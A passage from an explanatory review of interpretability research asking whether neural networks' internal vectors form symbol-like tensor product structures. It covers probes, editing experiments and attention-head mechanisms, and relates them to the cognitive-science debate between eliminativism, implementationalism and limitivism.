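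The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours represent squares that are also neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues tried to predict the similarity of two square vectors from how many rows and columns apart the squares are. The R² was 0.54 for OthelloGPT and 0.24 for the artificial code with random vectors. It was 0.03 when they trained the probe on boards with randomly coloured squares. So some of the pattern comes from the probe and from typical Othello positions, but a good deal of it comes from OthelloGPT's vectors.

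They also edited the vectors to change one square's state, and the network's predicted legal moves then matched the new board almost perfectly. Edits with the linear probes worked about as well. In both cases the researchers tried a range of strengths for each edit, which makes success easier. They suggest that the directions found by linear probes may be projections of a more structured code, but they do not claim that OthelloGPT itself uses tensor products.

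Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, use another member of the family of vector symbolic architectures, and apply it to six LLMs with 355 million to 109 billion parameters. The inputs are analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", where the missing word is "peso". Each of 2,996 concepts has a random vector of 4,096 numbers, all 1 or −1. To bind two concepts, one multiplies their vectors number by number, and multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding:

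Mexico × peso = (1, −1, −1, 1) × (1, 1, −1, −1) = (1, −1, 1, −1)

(1, −1, 1, −1) × Mexico = (1, 1, −1, −1) = peso

A neural network with 55 to 71 million parameters learns to turn the LLM's vectors at the last token into the code for the whole analogy, (Denmark × krone) + (Mexico × peso), with each component reduced to its sign. The researchers then unbind "Mexico" from the result and find the closest concept. Averaged over the six LLMs, that concept was the missing word in 83% of cases. In analogies with numbers, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe usually found no concept.

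The LLMs did much worse when they had to produce the word. The best, OLMo-2, gave it as the most likely next token 48% of the time. Llama 4 did so only 8% of the time, partly because it often predicted a space first. Bronzini and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the models encode answers they fail to output. But the probe might supply the answer, because training and testing use the same pairs of concepts in differently worded prompts. A network of this size could learn that Mexico goes with peso and need only the idea of Mexican currency from the LLM. Withholding some pairs from training would show how often this happens.

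The probe also cannot show that an LLM binds concepts by multiplication, because it learns to produce multiplied pairs whatever the form of its input. DISCOVER's fit is more restrictive, since it allows only the tensor product formula between the symbols and the network's vector.

### Whether the derivations support the formula

Zhang and McCoy show that if a network's vectors follow the formula, then analogies, linear probes, SAEs and patching should all work. These tools do work, but they would also work under the rival hypothesis, in which the network has an unrelated vector for every word in every role, so their success doesn't show that the formula is right. As explained earlier, analogies and patching succeed in such a network. An SAE can also list the network's word-role pairs, and linear probes can tell the pairs apart if their vectors are independent.

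The fitted formulas could also have matched such a network. For lists, there are about 20 symbols and 9 roles, and the filler and role vectors have 64 numbers each. For sentences, the 82 words have vectors of at least 128 numbers, and the three roles have vectors of 4. These vectors are large enough that W can map every filler-role pair to its own arbitrary vector. Zhang and McCoy suggest that different probes may draw on shared filler representations, since the constructed probes reuse the same filler vectors for every role. But because W is so flexible, this reuse in the formula doesn't establish that the network reuses them too.

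The four tools all come from fits to the same kind of vectors, and most of them are almost certain to work once a fit is good, so they are not four independent confirmations. The derivations do show how the tools are related, including why an SAE's feature and a probe's weights can be nearly the same and why a patch resembles an analogy. A separate vector for every pair would also explain these connections, but it would require many more vectors.

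Withholding pairs from the fitting separates the two hypotheses, and Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory test that does this. For lists, they left out one number in each of the six positions and tested the formula on lists containing at least one of the missing pairs. Substitution accuracy averaged 94%, with 100% for the plain networks and 82% for the GRU that copies. Most of these lists contain only one missing pair, and McCoy and colleagues' strict baseline is already 100% for such lists, so the accuracy is weak evidence.

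R² is more informative here. It fell only from 0.952 on ordinary test lists to 0.929 on lists with missing pairs. If the six positions contribute equally to the variance, a formula that could not predict what to add for a missing pair would have left about another sixth of the variance unexplained. For the three sentence models, the researchers withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and R² fell from 0.973 to 0.951. Only three words vary in these sentences, so R² would probably have fallen much further if the formula could not predict what to add for the subject or the object.

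These results support the multiplication in the formula without using any of the derived tools. The derivations could add support through one further experiment. Training an ordinary probe to recognise "professor" as a subject requires sentences in which "professor" is the subject. A formula fitted without such sentences still provides the weights for that probe, by combining its estimates for "professor" as an object with its estimates for other subjects. If the probe then worked on the network's real vectors, a separate vector for every pair of word and role could not explain its success.

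## What the findings show about symbols and compositionality

The vectors in trained networks are often organized much like symbolic structures, at least for short lists and for sentences generated from templates. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about what such a finding would mean for theories of the mind. The brain is also a neural network, so if networks can reason and use language without symbols, perhaps people do too. McCoy and colleagues divide the main views into eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism, and they defend limitivism.

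### Three views of symbols in networks

Eliminativists want to remove symbols from theories of cognition. David Rumelhart and James McClelland made a famous case for this with their 1986 past-tense network. A traditional account of the English past tense has a rule that adds "-ed" and a list of exceptions such as "sang". Their network replaced both with one set of weights that produced regular and irregular forms. It could also learn partial patterns such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang", which are too regular for a list and too limited for a rule. Eliminativists think much of language is like this, and that a grammar is a rough summary of what people do. McClelland and colleagues later described symbolic theories as "occasionally useful but often misleading".

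In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for implementationalism, the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by running one internally. As Griffiths and colleagues summarise the argument, anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system has this property, called systematicity, by construction, because both sentences use the same parts and the same rules. Whether a network has it depends on its training. If a network reliably has it, Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that the network is merely the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

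Gary Marcus supported this view in 1998 with networks that failed to extend simple rules. He trained one network to repeat binary numbers, using only examples that ended in 0. When he tested it on numbers that ended in 1, it still output a 0 at the end.

Paul Smolensky defended limitivism in 1988. He compared symbolic theories of the mind to Newton's mechanics, which predicts the motion of everyday objects very well but is less exact than quantum theory. On his view, the exact laws of cognition would describe the activity of units, and a grammar or a logic would only approximate the large-scale result. McCoy and colleagues formulate limitivism as the claim that networks approach symbol systems in some limit. They don't specify the limit, which could be unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision, fully discrete choices or the absence of noise.

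### What each side can claim

Eliminativists can point to the networks and sentence encoders that kept little word order, and to the networks whose vectors fit none of the role schemes. The edits to GPT-OSS are harder for them to explain. If the model's symbols were only a rough summary of its behaviour, changing the role of "polite" in its vectors should not reliably move the adjective in its answer. Eliminativists could reply that the researchers chose domains where symbols were bound to work, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could do all of their tasks perfectly. This reply has some force, but eliminativists who make it give up the general claim that networks do without symbols and defend it only for less orderly domains.

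Implementationalists can cite the near-perfect fits to small networks and the tests with withheld pairs, which suggest that a general rule connects fillers and roles. But networks often fail on new combinations, whereas a symbol system that can interpret "jump" and "walk twice" can also interpret "jump twice". Marcus could answer that, as his view predicts, the networks that fail have not implemented a symbol system. If so, the formula should fit their vectors badly.

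McCoy and colleagues choose limitivism mainly because about one in ten edits to GPT-OSS fails and because the readers trained on LLM vectors did better with fitted vectors than with real ones. They take both results as signs that the structure is only approximately symbolic.

These results don't clearly distinguish limitivism from implementationalism. A computer chip also represents 0 and 1 only approximately, as voltages that vary a little, but it still implements a symbol system because its circuits restore each voltage to a clean level before passing it on. Small deviations therefore count against implementationalism only if they change what the system does. In the plain recurrent network that reverses lists, the formula misses about 17% of the variance and the decoder still makes no mistakes, which looks much like the chip. The failed edits to GPT-OSS look more like evidence for limitivism,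 but flaws in the fit could also cause them.

Limitivism fits the range of results best, but partly because it rules out so little. It is compatible with almost any score between chance and a perfect score until its defenders say which limit they mean.

McCoy and colleagues add that even a network that implemented a symbol system exactly might differ from a conventional program in important ways. It might cope better with damage or noise, and it could learn its symbols from data through small adjustments to its weights. Implementationalists could accept these differences and attribute them to how the symbol system is implemented.

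### Are the constituents really there?

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that tensor products do not answer the challenge from systematicity. Anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" also writes the word "cats". For Fodor and McLaughlin, "cats" is a constituent of the sentence because it is present whenever the sentence is.

A tensor product has no such parts. In the earlier example with two-letter lists, A in first place contributes (1, −1), A in second place contributes (1, 1), and the constant is (0.5, −2). The network holds only their sum, (2.5, −2), so none of its units has the activities 1 and −1. The same sum could also come from (3, 2), (−1, −2) and the same constant, and the network's state gives no basis for choosing between the two divisions. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents are imaginary and cannot cause anything. They also objected that Smolensky had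 shown only that a network *can* be systematic, while a theory of the mind has to explain why people must be.

Smolensky replied in 1995. He accepted that all the causing happens between units, but argued that the constituents can still explain what the units do. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the two numbers it receives:

| Letters | Encoding | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (2.5, −2) | 0.5 |
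| B A | (3.5, −3) | 0.5 |
| A B | (3.5, −1) | 2.5 |
| B B | (4.5, −2) | 2.5 |

The unit responds only to the second letter, and the reason is easier to see from the constituents than from the individual numbers. A in first place adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the unit's input, and B in first place adds 2 − 2 = 0. This explanation works because a weighted sum treats each constituent separately. Real networks also apply nonlinear operations, which mix the contributions, so researchers have to test whether the constituents still explain the output.

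The editing experiments test whether pairs of symbols and structural roles cause the network's behaviour. They change one pair's contribution to the vector in a network with many nonlinear layers, and the output usually changes as it would for the new input. On a common philosophical account, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, and by that standard the pairs are causes. Fodor and McLaughlin could object that the edit alters every number in the vector, so the whole vector is the cause. But their point that any division of the vector is as good as any other no longer holds. Edits based on the wrong structural role mostly fail, so the fitted division predicts the network's behaviour better than most others would.

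Yet the edits don't fully identify the constituents. If we add (10, 0) to the contribution of every second letter and subtract it from the constant, A in second place becomes (11, 1), B becomes (12, 2) and the constant becomes (−9.5, −2). All four encodings stay the same, and changing A to B still adds (1, 1). So for lists of fixed length, the experiments show what *changing* the second letter does, but not which vector is "A in second place". A constituent in this sense is a way the vector can vary independently of the rest. This is a weaker kind of constituent than a word on a page, but it seems sufficient to explain what a network does with its input.

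The complaint about necessity is harder to answer. Standard networks can learn a task without becoming systematic, as their failures on "jump twice" show, so their architecture alone cannot explain why people are systematic.

### From finished vectors to the computation

Besides structures, a symbol system has operations, such as looking up the value of a variable, comparing two symbols or applying a rule. A good fit describes only the finished vector, not how the network builds, uses or learns to produce it. Other researchers have studied these processes directly, mostly in tasks where a model must remember which things belong together.

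Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model links paired words by adding matching identifier vectors to them. For example, a model might read "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and have to answer "tall". "Alice" and "friendly" get one identifier, and "Bob" and "tall" get another. To answer, the model finds the attribute with the same identifier as "Bob".

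The model can add the identifiers without multiplying because each word has its own token vector. Addition becomes ambiguous only when one vector holds several pairs, as the vector at a full stop does. Binding by identifiers is therefore compatible with tensor products elsewhere in the same model, but it is not evidence for them.

Feng and Steinhardt also found that the identifiers lie in a continuous space. Vectors between two working identifiers, or beyond them, often work too, while random vectors do not. The model has trouble distinguishing identifiers that are close together. In a conventional program, two variables are either the same or different, so this result fits limitivism better than implementationalism.

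Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models use three mechanisms to retrieve such pairs. The positional mechanism works well for items near the beginning or end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle. The lexical mechanism finds an item through the word it is paired with, and the reflexive mechanism points directly to the item. The researchers confirmed this in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. The fits at full stops used lists of at most five nouns, and this result suggests that a formula with positional roles may fit the middle items of much longer lists badly.

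### Heads that handle variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced a complete rule-following process in Llama3-70B. The model receives two examples of a pattern and has to finish a third:

cup tree cup, lamp road lamp, fish door …

The answer is "fish" because the rule is ABA. Under ABB, it would be "door". The words are arbitrary, so the model cannot rely on which words usually occur together. The model was right 95% of the time.

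The researchers found three groups of attention heads, which are the parts of a Transformer layer that pass information between tokens:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within an example and mark the last one as A or B, depending on which earlier word it matches.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether the next item should be A or B.
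3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it into the answer.

To locate the heads that represent A and B rather than particular words, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Both end in "cup", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied each head's output from one prompt into the other and checked whether the model's preference shifted towards the other rule's answer. They then switched off the heads with the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off heads with small effects in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads to get the same result.

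Implementationalists can reasonably cite this result as support, since the model seems to use variables and look up their values. Yang and colleagues say it partly vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn, but not the further claim that such mechanisms must be innate. They also found traces of the particular words in the outputs of the first two groups of heads, so the variables are only approximately abstract. This might help explain why language models, like people, judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

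Retrieval heads are closely related to unbinding. In attention, each token i has a key kᵢ, which other tokens can search for, and a value vᵢ, which they can copy. A token that needs information sends out a query q. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) connected a simplified, linear form of attention with tensor products. Its result is

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ) q

The right-hand side is a tensor product representation with values as fillers and keys as roles, and the query unbinds it. Standard attention sharpens the weights so that the best match dominates, which reduces intrusions from other fillers. A Transformer could therefore do something very similar to unbinding without storing the sum in a single vector. This would fit the finding that editing a word's own vectors is usually enough to change the word in GPT-OSS's answer, but nobody has shown that GPT-OSS reads its fitted pairs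 this way.

Smolensky and colleagues (2025) wrote symbolic programs that learn a pattern from examples in the prompt, then translated them into Transformer networks that use tensor products. Their work shows that a Transformer can run such a program, but it does not show that training produces one.

### Data, bias or mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the old dispute mixes up different levels of explanation. They use David Marr's example of a bird, in which aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers and muscles explain how a particular bird flies. Similarly, symbolic systems may describe the problem a mind or network has to solve, even if the mechanism that solves it is not symbolic. They point out that neural networks show human-like abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems such as language, mathematics and computer code.

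If Griffiths and colleagues are right, behaviour is poor evidence for symbols in the mechanism. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that no training sentence shares, and such novelty used to count as evidence for symbolic rules in the mind. Griffiths and colleagues ask instead for new kinds of evidence, including a better understanding of how networks work inside. The 2026 results provide some of this evidence, and they suggest that the symbols are not only in the training data. McCoy is an author of both papers.

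Symbols can also enter through a learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP* (McCoy, 2025) describes how to give a network such a bias through meta-learning on artificial languages that a probabilistic grammar generates. The network learned new languages of this kind in 10 milliseconds to 3 minutes, while an explicitly symbolic model took one minute to seven days. The network could also learn from 8 million words of speech to children, which was not feasible for the symbolic model. Fitting the formula to this network and to an ordinary one would show whether a symbolic bias also makes the vectors more symbolic.

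In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the ABA and ABB rules to test the roles of data and architecture. They measured how often an edit made a network follow the opposite rule. The edit resembles constituent surgery, but uses averages over many examples instead of a fitted formula. It changes the vector at the last word of the example by subtracting the average vector for one rule and adding the average for the other.

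| Training data | Edits that switched the rule |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100, two rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100, ten rules | 95% |
| Any word can be A or B | 98% |
| Every word always A or always B | Near 0% |

With 200 examples, the networks had not learned to handle new prompts. With a vocabulary of 100 and two rules, they solved new prompts even though the edit almost never worked. Li and Webb conclude that these networks had found a statistical shortcut. This conclusion challenges the strict implementationalist view that only a symbol system could behave this way, but the edit may instead have missed a rule that the networks stored elsewhere.

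Architecture mattered much less. Transformers without some of the features that seem useful for symbols still reached about 90% to 100%. A multi-layer perceptron with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the Transformer. The result concerns one kind of edit on simple tasks, so it does not show that the perceptron and the Transformer compute the answer in the same way. Even the small Transformers differed from Llama3-70B. They had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and they applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the final token.

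Diverse data cannot fully explain how people generalize. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could distinguish ABA from ABB patterns in new syllables after about two minutes of listening, whereas most of Li and Webb's networks trained on millions of prompts. Infants may have a useful bias from birth or from earlier experience, and the network results do not help decide which.

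### When the departures do the work

The departures from symbols might make networks good at natural language. People say "strong tea" and "a powerful engine", but rarely "powerful tea". A formula that adds separate contributions from "powerful" and "tea" cannot represent in one vector that the two words go badly together. Some linguists think much of language depends on which words go together in this way. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may succeed because they combine systematic structure with such statistical knowledge.

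Knowledge of which words go well together may plausibly lie in the part of an LLM's vectors that the formula misses, because that part depends on combinations of words. But the existing experiments provide little evidence for this. GPT-OSS did almost as well with fitted vectors as with its own on six tasks, so it did not need the missed part for them, and none of the tasks required this knowledge.

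A representation can also depart from discrete symbols and still be a tensor product. In what Smolensky and others call Gradient Symbol Systems, a role can have a blend of fillers. For "the bat", a network might fill the subject role with 0.8 of the animal and 0.2 of the club. OLMo-2 may do something similar, because in Zhang and McCoy's results the sparse autoencoder, whose word-role features can vary in strength, explained far more of the variance than the formula did. A natural next step would be to try a formula with graded fillers.

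### How to tell the positions apart

The most useful experiment would test how the part of the vector that the formula misses affects a language model's predictions on ordinary text. Researchers could replace the model's vectors with the fitted ones and measure how well it predicts the next word. For comparison, they could add random errors of the same size as the missed part to the model's own vectors.

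If implementationalists are right, the leftover is like the varying voltage in a chip, so removing it should do little harm to the predictions, and later layers should shrink it or not use it. Eliminativists should expect removing it to make the predictions much worse, and far worse than random errors would. Limitivists should expect a moderate loss, concentrated in cases such as "powerful tea", where a rule alone gives the wrong answer. The experiment needs a role scheme for ordinary text, and a bad scheme would produce a large leftover whichever view is correct. Learned roles would reduce this risk.

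The positions also lead to different predictions about training. Limitivists who take the limit to be endless training should expect the formula to fit better as training continues. Implementationalists should expect the formula to start fitting well when the model starts succeeding on new combinations. If eliminativists are right about natural language, the fit should get worse as a model learns more idioms and partial patterns.

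In Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies, accuracy rose early, but the edits began to work only after much more training, and then improved sharply. This may mean that a symbolic mechanism appeared suddenly, but a structure that strengthened gradually could also explain it. An edit counts as successful only when the network's answer changes, so a gradually strengthening structure could produce a sharp rise once it is strong enough to change the answer. Measuring R² throughout training would show whether the structure itself appears suddenly.
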